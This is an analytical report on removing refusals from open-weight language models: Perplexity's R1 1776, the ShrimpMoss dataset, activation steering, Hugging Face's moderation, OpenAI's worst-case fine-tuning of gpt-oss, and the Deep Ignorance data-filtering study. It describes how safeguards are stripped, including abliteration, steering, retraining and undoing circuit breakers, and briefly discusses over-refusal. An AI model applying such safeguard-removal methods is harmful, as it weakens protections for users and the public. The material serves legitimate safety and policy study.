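Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 on their 10,030 questions and found no censored replies. For 600 of the questions, they compared its answers with those R1 gave to a prompt that got R1 to answer. GPT-4.1 judged R1's answer more accurate in 58 per cent of cases, and o3, another OpenAI model, in 62.5 per cent. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto that he had only signed.

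No human checked the judges' verdicts on all 600 questions, and language models can make mistakes about obscure dissidents. Still, the result suggests that R1 already contained much of the information it refused to give, and that Perplexity's training may have introduced errors. Perplexity's own test measured whether replies were evasive or censored, so a confident false answer could easily pass.

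#### Refusals that came back

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision it refused none of ten groups of topics sensitive in China, but an 8-bit compressed copy refused all ten and would not explain what happened at Tiananmen Square. Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed model but was running a compressed version in its paid service, a problem it fixed by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues also used Perplexity's service, so they presumably ran their test after the fix.

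Lin and colleagues found that compression changed compliance only slightly in the modified models they tested. A possible reason Perplexity's model responded differently is that its training changed many parameters by very small amounts, which rounding then erased. Test results for an original model may therefore not hold for its compressed copies.

### ShrimpMoss and the report against it

ShrimpMoss, a public dataset from January 2025, contains prompts in English, Mandarin and Cantonese but no model answers. One group of prompts covers subjects likely to trigger censorship or propaganda in Chinese models, and the other covers similar subjects that should not. The dataset's author, who uses the name Nafnlaus, made it for abliteration and generated it with a model from the French company Mistral. The model's licence does not restrict the use of its output.

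A dataset like this can help reduce refusals, but it doesn't supply better answers. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that abliteration removed refusals but left a bias about Taiwan that varied with the script of the question. The study used paired statements, one reflecting Taiwan's constitution and actual government and the other Beijing's position. The bias can be strong in the original models. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), all six Chinese models failed a ten-question test on Taiwan's sovereignty, and R1 scored zero in both Chinese and English.

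On 5 February 2025, ShrimpMoss's author, Nafnlaus (2025), complained on Hugging Face's forum that somebody had reported the dataset to the site. In the post, *Please tell me that HF doesn't actually humour reports from PRC nationalists*, Nafnlaus blamed Chinese nationalists but did not identify who filed the report or which rule it cited. Nobody replied.

The public record does not show whether Hugging Face rejected the report, asked for changes or never ruled on it. A user's Hugging Face profile page, apparently from April 2025 or later, still listed ShrimpMoss among the user's liked datasets, so the host had probably not removed it by then. The case shows that people can use a reporting system against data meant to counter censorship, but not that Hugging Face gave in to such pressure.

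### Removing political refusals while keeping others

Many supporters of these datasets want a model that will discuss Tiananmen but still refuse to help build a bomb. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), from the company Multiverse Computing, is the most direct test of this. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of three Qwen models while the models ran, without retraining them, and measured refusals on 340 political prompts about China and 100 plainly harmful ones. A language model judged the replies, so evasive answers that repeated the government's position also counted as refusals.

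| Model | Political prompts refused, before and after | Harmful prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, reasoning | 92.35% → 23.82% | 99% → 99% |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning | 81.47% → 34.71% | 98% → 78% |
| 4 billion parameters, no reasoning | 89.12% → 32.65% | 99% → 55% |

Selective removal worked well in the largest model and poorly in the small ones. García-Ferrero and colleagues think that a large model represents political and safety refusals separately, while a small one represents them together. This is plausible, but three models from one family are too few to confirm it. They tried eight versions of the adjustment on the large model. Seven lowered its refusal rate on harmful prompts to between 81 and 92 per cent, so choosing the best version may overstate how well the method works. The successful version lowered the model's score on a set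 of engineering questions from 76.88 to 67.70 per cent.

The adjustment by García-Ferrero and colleagues may also have removed some refusals worth keeping, even though the score on the separate safety test did not change. Naseh and colleagues found that an OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, refused about 83 per cent of a public collection of prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, because many asked for something that would be harmful in any country. García-Ferrero and colleagues apparently drew their 340 prompts from the same collection. If those prompts are typical of it, the adjusted 80-billion-parameter model gave an answer where o3-mini-high would have refused for at least 59 per cent of them. Some of those refusals may have been overcautious. But García-Ferrero and colleagues considered a refusal rate of 30 to 40 per cent reasonable, since some prompts incited insurrection, and their best result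 fell below that range.

#### What is known about R1 1776

Perplexity's model card includes tests of censorship, mathematics and reasoning, but none of dangerous requests. Rager and colleagues found that the compressed 70-billion-parameter copy still refused requests about weapons, cybersecurity and self-harm. That copy also kept its political refusals, so the finding does not show that Perplexity removed political refusals while preserving refusals of dangerous requests.

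The original R1 also refused fewer unsafe requests than many chat models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that it answered a substantial portion of unsafe prompts, and attributes this to a lack of extensive safety training. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), an updated R1 scored 30.0 per cent for harmful answers, compared with 11.7 per cent for GPT-4.1. If R1 1776 answered many dangerous requests, Perplexity's training would therefore not necessarily be the cause. Finding out would require testing R1 and R1 1776 at full precision on the same harmful prompts.

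### Whether censorship and safety are the same thing

Some argue that "safety" and "censorship" are two names for the same mechanism, which is largely correct as a description of training. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 censored replies about Taiwan. The model then gave censored replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and began to censor other sensitive subjects. Safety training can work with similarly few examples, and it can likewise extend too far, making a model refuse harmless requests.

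Governments and companies can also describe political restrictions as safety measures. China, for example, says its rules protect national security and social stability. Models from outside China refuse political questions too. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), every model tested refused some questions about political figures, and Claude and GPT refused more often when asked in Chinese. Anyone who accepts Hartford's view that no single culture should set the rules could conclude that American refusals should be treated the same way as Chinese ones.

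The reply is that refusals can share a mechanism without being equally justified, because it matters what a model refuses and who decided that it should. Naseh and colleagues separate "global" censorship, which all major models share, from "local" censorship by one developer. The distinction works for bomb-making instructions, but the three models they used to check for global censorship were all American, so the method would classify any political bias those companies shared as a global norm.

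Pan and Xu instead define censorship by who made the decision, as restrictions that a government compels companies to apply. On its own, this definition is too broad to settle which refusals are wrong, since democracies also ban some material, such as images of child sexual abuse. Whether a refusal is wrong also depends on what the rule restricts and how free the public is to challenge it.

The country swap used by Liu and colleagues offers a more practical test. Instructions for a bomb are as dangerous in Canada as in China, so a safety refusal should not depend on the country. A refusal to help with a peaceful petition only when it concerns China protects a particular government. Some of these refusals could be innocent, since organising a petition may put the user at greater risk in China, and this might partly explain the American models' behaviour. But a model could warn the user about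 that risk and still help.

Many of R1's replies are also less honest than an ordinary safety refusal. A user who receives a refusal knows that the model has withheld something, whereas a stock statement of Beijing's position looks like an answer. The same standard of honesty applies to R1 1776. Perplexity chose the 300 topics and the answers, and without access to its sources or training data, users cannot easily tell which answers are wrong.

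## How Hugging Face moderates datasets and modified models

In June 2022 the AI researcher Yannic Kilcher uploaded a model called GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. The site had no content policy that covered the model, and the dispute over it appears to have prompted the company to write one. The policy now applies to datasets as well as models, but it is still unclear on whether people may share material whose main effect is to make a model refuse fewer requests.

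### The precedent of GPT-4chan

According to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Kilcher made the model by training GPT-J, an open base model, on a published dataset of more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board known for far-right hate. He then used a bot to post on the same board more than 30,000 times. On Hugging Face, anyone could download the model or try it in a browser. A graduate student who gave it harmless tweets to continue got a racial slur in one reply and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in another.

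After three days, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wrote that he did not support the experiment. He was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser demo and one-click deployment. Staff later decided to block access completely. One anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool", an argument people still make for modified models.

GPT-4chan was built on GPT-J, which had no refusals to remove. GPT-4chan's behaviour came from a dataset of harmful posts that researchers had published in 2020, and blocking the model did not affect that dataset. GPT-J was also openly available, so anyone with enough computing power could have repeated the training.

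### What the policy bans

Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, had few content rules beyond a ban on anything misleading, unlawful or in breach of somebody's rights, but they let the company remove whatever gave it "a concern". Hugging Face published a fuller policy in August 2022, two months after the release of GPT-4chan. The policy set guidelines for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets the company only invited public feedback.

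In June 2023, Hugging Face revised its policy to put everything under one set of rules. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company named consent as a core value, covering both what users see and how others represent them. It also promised to intervene in conflicts between users and uploaders only when necessary.

The version of Hugging Face's content policy online in October 2026 is dated 10 April 2025, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* in ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. The policy bans hate speech, harassment, terrorist content, sexual material that involves minors or lacks consent, and publishing private information (ConductAtlas, *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*). It also bans content "designed to" disrupt computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code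 (ConductAtlas, *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*).

These bans apply to both datasets and models. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* count data, text and software as "content", and define a dataset as a structured collection of samples for training models.

None of these clauses mentions refusals, but Lin and colleagues treat uploading a modified model as a violation of the policy. That reading is too broad, because their list includes ordinary base models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, and a model that answers every question isn't necessarily designed for any of the banned purposes.

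#### The part played by intent

Gorwa and Veale write that a host can judge an upload by what its maker intended, how people have used it, or how they could use it. They compare these to legal rules based on intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intent is the easiest to assess because the upload's name and description often reveal it. Checking actual use requires monitoring what happens outside the site, and judging potential use requires technical expertise and some foresight.

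The ban covers content "designed to" gain unauthorised access, so whether it applies depends on intent. A refusal-filtered dataset of recipes and homework help is hard to object to under such a rule, because it contains nothing on the banned list and its maker can truthfully describe it as training data for a general assistant.

Harmful-content datasets are easier to act against because the text itself may be hate speech or malicious code. But moderators who looked only at the text would also flag safety data such as WildGuardMix. They need to know a dataset's purpose to tell the two apart, and often their only evidence is a dataset card written by the uploader.

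Hugging Face also requires users to take appropriate steps, before uploading anything, to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. An uploader could breach this rule without intending any harm. Sharing a dataset that teaches a model to answer every request might breach it, although Hugging Face does not explain in its policy what steps would be appropriate for training data.

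The company can also restrict content that isn't on its own list when machine learning creates new risks. ConductAtlas points out that this clause sets no criteria, procedure or notice requirements. Hugging Face could therefore restrict refusal-stripping datasets without changing its policy, and uploaders would have little basis for predicting which ones.

### Reports and the steps that can follow

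Anyone can report a dataset or model by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and adding a description. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion where the uploader and others can respond. Anyone who reads the discussion can also find the material through it. People can instead write privately to the company's safety team.

Under the clause in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, Hugging Face staff who have reviewed a report can ask the uploader for changes, lower the item's ranking, add a "Not For All Audiences" label, restrict interactions, disable or remove the item, or suspend the account. Uploaders who disagree can complain by email or turn to a certified body that settles disputes out of court. The policy sets no deadline for answering these complaints, whereas a copyright claimant has 14 business days to take legal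 action after a valid counter-notice.

Access conditions are a milder option. Hugging Face lets uploaders require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading. This can deter casual misuse of a research dataset, but it offers little protection if the uploader wants the dataset to spread, because the details go to the uploader.

#### What the label measures

Lin and colleagues found the "Not For All Audiences" label on 1,916 of the 11,598 modified models they studied, or 16.52 per cent. They interpret this as the share that Hugging Face had identified as violating its policy. The figure probably overstates that share, because uploaders can add the label themselves. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the label as a tag in the repository's card that helps people avoid violent and sexual content they did not ask for. Many uploaders of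 erotic role-play models presumably add it as a courtesy.

Even as a content warning, the label is incomplete. The cards of 3,446 models on the list advertised sexual or similar role-play, so at least 1,530 of those models had no label. The figures also don't show how often Hugging Face removes models, because the count excludes any it had already deleted.

#### Waiting for reports

Lin and colleagues write that Hugging Face acts on modified models only after users report them. But when a reporter asked about models for making sexual deepfakes, a company spokesperson said staff were "always working on identifying" violations, including reported ones. She did not answer when also asked whether the company searches for such models itself, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The accounts of the most prolific uploaders were still active when the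 article appeared.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code. These scans protect people who download the files, but they would not detect that refusals had been deleted from a dataset.

Lin and colleagues want hosts to look for modified models before anyone complains. Doing the same for datasets would be harder than their classifier's accuracy suggests, because the datasets are so rare. They found 559 refusal-filtered and harmful-content datasets, while Hugging Face now hosts about 500,000 datasets. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the ordinary datasets, it would produce about 5,000 false alarms, nine times the number found. The true number is certainly higher than 559, since the study covered only datasets named in some model cards, but staff would still have to check most of the results by hand.

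### Removals in practice

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model released that August. The uploader had weakened the model's refusals by abliteration and marketed the result for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that similar models stayed online. The same uploader still offered another modified version of GLM-5.3, with conditions on access, and other uploaders advertised their models for cyberattacks. The makers of one of these models claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one model.

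The removed model fits the ban on content designed for unauthorised access. If Hugging Face removed it because of its description, an uploader could comply by deleting a few words from the name and model card without changing the parameters. But the description alone would not explain why other models with equally explicit descriptions stayed up. Perhaps someone reported this model and nobody reported the others, as one would expect in a system that relies on complaints.

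Hugging Face was also inconsistent in an earlier case. In 2023 it removed two models that apparently made an imitation of Xi Jinping's voice sing, but it did not remove singing models of Biden, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. Gorwa and Veale found that staff had justified one removal by citing the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited religious and political activities. They could not establish who had complained. Enforcing a licence lets the host avoid deciding whether a model is dangerous, but it also gives anyone who writes a restrictive licence some control over political satire.

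There is no known case of Hugging Face removing or restricting a dataset because it was meant to strip refusals. The outcome of the best-documented complaint, the report against ShrimpMoss, is unknown. Hugging Face may have removed such datasets without leaving a public record. It publishes takedown requests from governments and companies, and had listed ten by November 2023, but one of the two Xi models disappeared without a corresponding request on that list.

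### The argument over hosting

More than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such a collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but objects to a popular website distributing models with the safeguards already removed to everyone else.

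Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, replied that removing refusals just "turns a model into an answering machine". He told NPR that AI models are used for crime because they are tools, and he compared them to search engines.

Andrew Arditi said he felt "a bit torn". His view carries some weight because he helped lay the scientific groundwork for abliteration in 2024.

Woodward's argument depends on how much easier hosting makes misuse, and the growth in applications after Ollama simplified installation suggests that convenience matters. But Heretic has since weakened the argument, because people who can't find a modified model can often make one with two lines of instructions, sometimes in only a few minutes.

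Weidmann's comparison works best for a general model that its maker has not advertised for crime. It is a poor defence of a model marketed for breaking into computers, because the maker has announced that use. It doesn't fully answer Woodward either, since a shop that sells knives can still refuse to sell them to some customers.

A refusal-filtered dataset has no effect until someone trains a model on it, which takes more skill than downloading a finished model, so in that respect the case against hosting it is weaker than for a modified model. The case is stronger in another respect when a dataset contains harmful content, because it can include usable instructions in plain text that a reader can follow without a model.

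According to NPR's summary, the *International AI Safety Report* says hosts can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. The report also warns that legitimate and malicious uses can be hard to tell apart once a model's weights are public.

### How GitHub and ModelScope compare

GitHub has dealt with dual-use software for longer than Hugging Face has. It hosts Metasploit, a collection of tools for breaking into computers that security professionals use to find weaknesses. But in 2021 it removed code showing how to exploit four flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hacking groups were already exploiting those flaws. Researchers protested the removal, partly because publishing such code after a fix is normal practice and partly because Microsoft owns GitHub.

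GitHub then proposed a ban on malware that supported ongoing attacks. After further objections, it adopted a narrower rule aimed at attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. Gorwa and Veale note that this let the company avoid judging what researchers may publish. A similar rule at Hugging Face would leave nearly every modified model and dataset online, because the harm happens on other people's computers.

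GitHub was stricter about sexual abuse. In 2019 it quickly removed copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images of women, though imitations were still on the site in late 2023. It also seems to have resisted political requests more than Hugging Face did. When a Beijing industry association asked it in 2021 to remove software that imitated Xi Jinping's voice, much of the software stayed available in Europe.

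Models spread from one host to another. Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for the models on their list and found 3,826 of them, or 33 per cent. OpenCSG had 2,473, ModelScope (a Chinese platform launched by Alibaba) 1,670, Kaggle 83, John Snow Labs 78 and WiseModel one. Some models were on several platforms, so these counts add up to more than 3,826. The true number of models on these platforms is probably higher, because the researchers searched by name and uploader and would have missed renamed copies.

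The model cards on these platforms named Hugging Face as the source. Smaller hosts copy popular models to attract users, so the original makers may have done nothing to create many of these copies. The researchers told Hugging Face and all five platforms about their findings. OpenCSG and WiseModel promised improvements, but the study reports no promise from ModelScope or the others. The researchers did not look for copied datasets or measure how often ModelScope removes anything, so the study can't show which host is stricter.

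### The host's legal duties

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, hosts are generally not liable for illegal user uploads they do not know about, but they must act once they find out. The law does not require hosts to search everything users upload, which may help explain why Hugging Face relies so heavily on reports.

The act relies on other laws to define what is illegal. Deleting the refusals from a dataset of lawful conversations does not make it illegal, so a complaint under the act would not force Hugging Face to remove it. Datasets of harmful content, however, may be illegal. Gorwa and Veale give the example of British terrorism law, which covers information likely to be useful to someone preparing an attack. They think a language model that could paraphrase a terrorist manual would probably meet that standard. A dataset containing the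 same instructions would be a simpler case, because a court would not have to decide whether a model's parameters "contain" a text.

Hosts must also enforce their own terms proportionately, give affected uploaders in the EU reasons for a removal, and offer a way to complain. The uploader of the GLM-5.3 version may therefore have received an explanation that the public did not. These duties make it risky for a host to delete thousands of datasets based on an inaccurate classifier.

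Stricter obligations apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face probably has far fewer. It claims more than 18 million users worldwide, although the law also counts visitors without an account. Gorwa and Veale think the threshold suits social media better than model hosts, because a few thousand developers can download a model and build services that affect far more people.

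Researchers concluded in 2023 that model hosts such as Hugging Face fell into a gap between platform law and AI law. Australia has since filled part of that gap. The *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), from the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives a "model distribution platform" its own category and list of measures. eSafety had found that Australians were using models from Hugging Face to create child sexual exploitation material. After the regulator raised concerns about compliance, Hugging Face changed its terms to require all account holders to minimise risks before uploading.

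SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government* reports that Hugging Face must enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, or risk fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. This legal obligation to enforce its own rules covers only child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. Australian law puts no similar pressure on the company over a dataset that makes a model more willing to discuss drugs or write malware.

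### Nvidia's planned purchase

The chipmaker Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about 12.93 billion dollars. Stokel-Walker referred to the "purchase" in November but linked only to that announcement, and by early December no one appears to have reported that the deal had closed.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises that the site will stay open to models "from every model builder" and will not require Nvidia's chips. He does not mention modified models or moderation in these promises. Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026) adds that Huang expects Nvidia's engineers to help improve safety and model evaluation. That could mean testing uploads for harmful behaviour, which Hugging Face has lacked the capacity to do at scale, or improving the website's security.

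The purchase also creates a conflict of interest like the one critics saw at GitHub in 2021. Nvidia has released more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, more than any other contributor. As owner, it would have to decide what to do about modified versions of its own and its competitors' models.

### What removal can achieve once copies exist

In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai announced that it would remove models made to depict real people. It gave uploaders a short time to prepare, and users quickly got around the ban. They organised an archive on the chat service Discord and, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, downloaded the models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face, a larger site.

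Supporters of modified text models are preparing in case hosts take down abliterated models. Weidmann told NPR he is working to keep Heretic available if that happens. Some alternative hosts have no moderators. In 2023, Gorwa and Veale listed a peer-to-peer service with no content policy.

Refusal-filtered datasets are especially hard to suppress because people can recreate them without having kept a copy. Deleting Hartford's version of the WizardLM data would achieve little while the original data and the filtering script remain public. Banning the script would also do little, because the list of stock phrases it filters by is easy to write. Harmful-content datasets take more work to replace if their makers collected or generated the examples themselves, so removing one soon after publication is more likely to limit its spread.

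Removing datasets can still make misuse less convenient. Nearly all the datasets named in the cards of modified models are on Hugging Face, so the company could break most of the existing links by removing them. Hugging Face also runs AutoTrain, a service that lets users train models on uploaded data without programming, and some makers of modified models have used it. If Hugging Face refused to run known harmful-content datasets on AutoTrain, inexperienced users would lose that help even if every dataset stayed online.

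Deleting a dataset also rules out research like Willison's comparison of Hartford's file with its source. If Hugging Face deletes the whole page, the dataset's card disappears too, and people who later find the examples in a training mixture have no way to learn where they came from. The company could keep that record by disabling the download but leaving the card online with a note explaining the removal.

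## Testing gpt-oss and filtering pretraining data before release

Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so those who expect users to strip its refusals have to plan for that before release. In August 2025, two groups published different approaches. OpenAI removed the refusals from its own model, gpt-oss, and measured what the altered versions could do. The research group EleutherAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute and others to filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, so that removing the model's refusals would expose little dangerous information.

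### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open-weight models often report how frequently the released version refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that these refusal rates are of little use for predicting how the model will behave after somebody retrains it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the team made one version without refusals and others that they also trained to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI did not publish any of these versions.

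The researchers considered an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker could do far more than the hobbyists who make most modified models. The researchers easily removed the refusals. The altered model refused almost no unsafe prompts and did about as well as before on general tests, so the decision to release depended on the model's capabilities.

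Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on severe risks, OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The researchers made two comparisons. The first was with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. They chose o3 because OpenAI had already judged it to be below High. The second was with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that anyone could download.

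On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. On the test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The altered model was far worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than R1-0528 with web access.

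On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to gpt-oss. The exception was a test on troubleshooting real laboratory procedures, where both the original and the altered gpt-oss clearly beat the other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public.

The extra hacking training did not clearly improve results on professional-level contest puzzles, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so removing refusals could not raise its score. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Better AI agents overcome these weaknesses, and by August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI was concerned enough about GLM-5.3 to have security partners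 test it before publishing the weights.

According to OpenAI's *gpt oss model card*, its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the test method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

OpenAI did not retrain the other open-weight models, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But an attacker might make gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI did, because OpenAI's training data were limited, its software tools were simple, and it did not try putting back the biology texts it had filtered out of pretraining.

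Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately altered version of its model.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss relied heavily on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another protects almost nobody and gives up the benefits of open weights, such as independent research and the ability to process private data on one's own computer.

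The argument becomes weaker when one developer after another uses it. Suppose *R*₀ is the danger from the models available today, and each δ is the amount that one further release adds:

$$R_n = R_0 + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_n$$

A rule that allows every release with a small δ does not limit the total increase across releases. If each new model scores four points higher than the best earlier one on a biology test, ten releases raise the best available score by 40 points. No developer has to report an increase of more than four points, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

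Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI, recommends periodically reviewing whether the combined effect of past releases should change the threshold for the next one.

The least cautious developers also strongly influence the baseline for judging new releases, which can make it easier for others to justify releasing similar models. Casper and colleagues found no mention of safety-focused data selection, tampering tests or training against tampering in DeepSeek's report on R1, although DeepSeek may have taken these measures without reporting them. An updated R1 was then one of the models that made the release of gpt-oss look like a small step.

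Comparing an open-weight model with a closed one is also difficult because OpenAI can monitor how people use o3 and block accounts, but cannot do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss. Two models with the same test score can therefore pose different risks, which is why Concordia AI and Z.AI want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability. OpenAI partly allowed for this by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, which assumes that attackers can get around all of o3's refusals.

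In August 2025 OpenAI could cite a low absolute risk as well as a low marginal one, because the altered gpt-oss remained below the High level. But the company was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released in July, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace. If they did, a low marginal risk would be a poor reason to release another open-weight model at that level.

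### Why removing refusals cannot restore missing knowledge

As Hartford argued, a model without refusals draws on what it learned in pretraining. The chance of getting a correct answer to a dangerous question therefore has two parts:

$$P(\text{correct answer}) = P(\text{model answers}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{model answers})$$

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a chat model answers 5 per cent of dangerous questions and gets 60 per cent of those answers right. It then answers 3 per cent of the questions correctly. If somebody strips its refusals and it answers 95 per cent of the questions, that share rises to 57 per cent. But if the model never learned the subject and gets only 5 per cent of its answers right, it will answer fewer than 5 per cent of the questions correctly even with its refusals stripped.

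A refusal-filtered dataset raises only the first factor, because its ordinary examples do not contain the missing knowledge. A model trained on it will probably give a vague or invented answer to a dangerous question, which a phrase test would still count as compliance. Abliteration has the same limitation.

A harmful-content dataset is different because its replies may include the missing facts. But its maker must first obtain those facts, and a few examples are unlikely to replace everything a model would have learned from thousands of scientific papers.

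### How Deep Ignorance filtered the data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on versions with much of the text related to biological threats removed. The architecture and amount of training were the same, so the researchers could attribute differences between the models to the filtering.

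The researchers designed a filter with two stages. First, a program searches each document for about 6,000 specialist terms, which a language model had collected from biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91 per cent of the total, stay in the data. This stage is fast and takes little compute. The remaining documents go to a classifier, a small language model trained to recognise the unwanted subject, and those it flags are removed. The second stage is meant to keep harmless documents that use the same vocabulary, such as an article about a hospital infection.

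The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train a model. EleutherAI's blog post about the research, *Deep Ignorance*, puts the number of documents at more than 400 million.

For the main part of pretraining, which covered 500 billion tokens, the researchers removed every document flagged by the term list, or 8.42 per cent of the total. They tried the classifier on the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more instructional and specialist text. The term list alone removed 9.36 per cent of the documents there, compared with 4.96 per cent when the classifier checked the flagged documents. If the classifier was right, nearly half of the documents flagged by the list were harmless. Hartford's phrase filter also flagged text that didn't need to be removed.

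### What the filtered models knew and relearned

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of background knowledge related to biological threats that doesn't ask for dangerous instructions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

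On this second version, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though by a smaller margin. The model filtered with the classifier showed no notable loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense, while the more strictly filtered model lost slightly on general knowledge. This was encouraging because the researchers had removed so many apparently harmless documents.

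They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens from papers on biological threats. All the models improved, but after 10,000 training steps the filtered ones still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model had at the start. Hartford's filtered WizardLM file was only about 96 megabytes, or perhaps 25 million tokens, and it covered all kinds of subjects. Restoring the missing biology therefore takes much more data than removing refusals, and the data has to be more specialised.

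The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It suppressed the biology knowledge about as well as filtering did, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid much of its effect. The same training did not improve the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not a large obstacle in absolute terms. Their training runs took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, which many people can afford. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. This is plausible for dangerous biology, although nobody has measured how much an attacker could achieve with a cheaper dataset.

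### Where filtering falls short

#### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model with it. A search tool could supply such information automatically, so web access may let a model make up for gaps in its training.

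Circuit breaking helped here because it also disrupted how the model processed information in the prompt. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

This weakness may matter less when the user could easily find the information without a model. It matters more if the model can find and combine sources that a novice would miss. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model that knows a subject would search for information about it more effectively, as human experts do, but they knew of no direct test in large models.

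#### Behaviour and overlapping skills

Filtering works less well against behaviour that needs little specialist knowledge. A model can write abuse without knowing any particular fact, and it can comply with a harmful request even if its answer is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist later training better than unfiltered models. Filtering therefore offers little protection against many of the uses that Lin and colleagues found for modified models, such as sexual role-play and hate speech.

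Hacking is also difficult to filter out, in this case because the skills needed to find and exploit a flaw in a program are closely related to those needed to fix it, and both depend on general programming ability. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. OpenAI's test gives some idea of the difficulty. gpt-oss failed mainly because of general weaknesses as an agent, which ordinary training could fix even if text about attacks had been filtered out.

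#### Size, cost and mistakes

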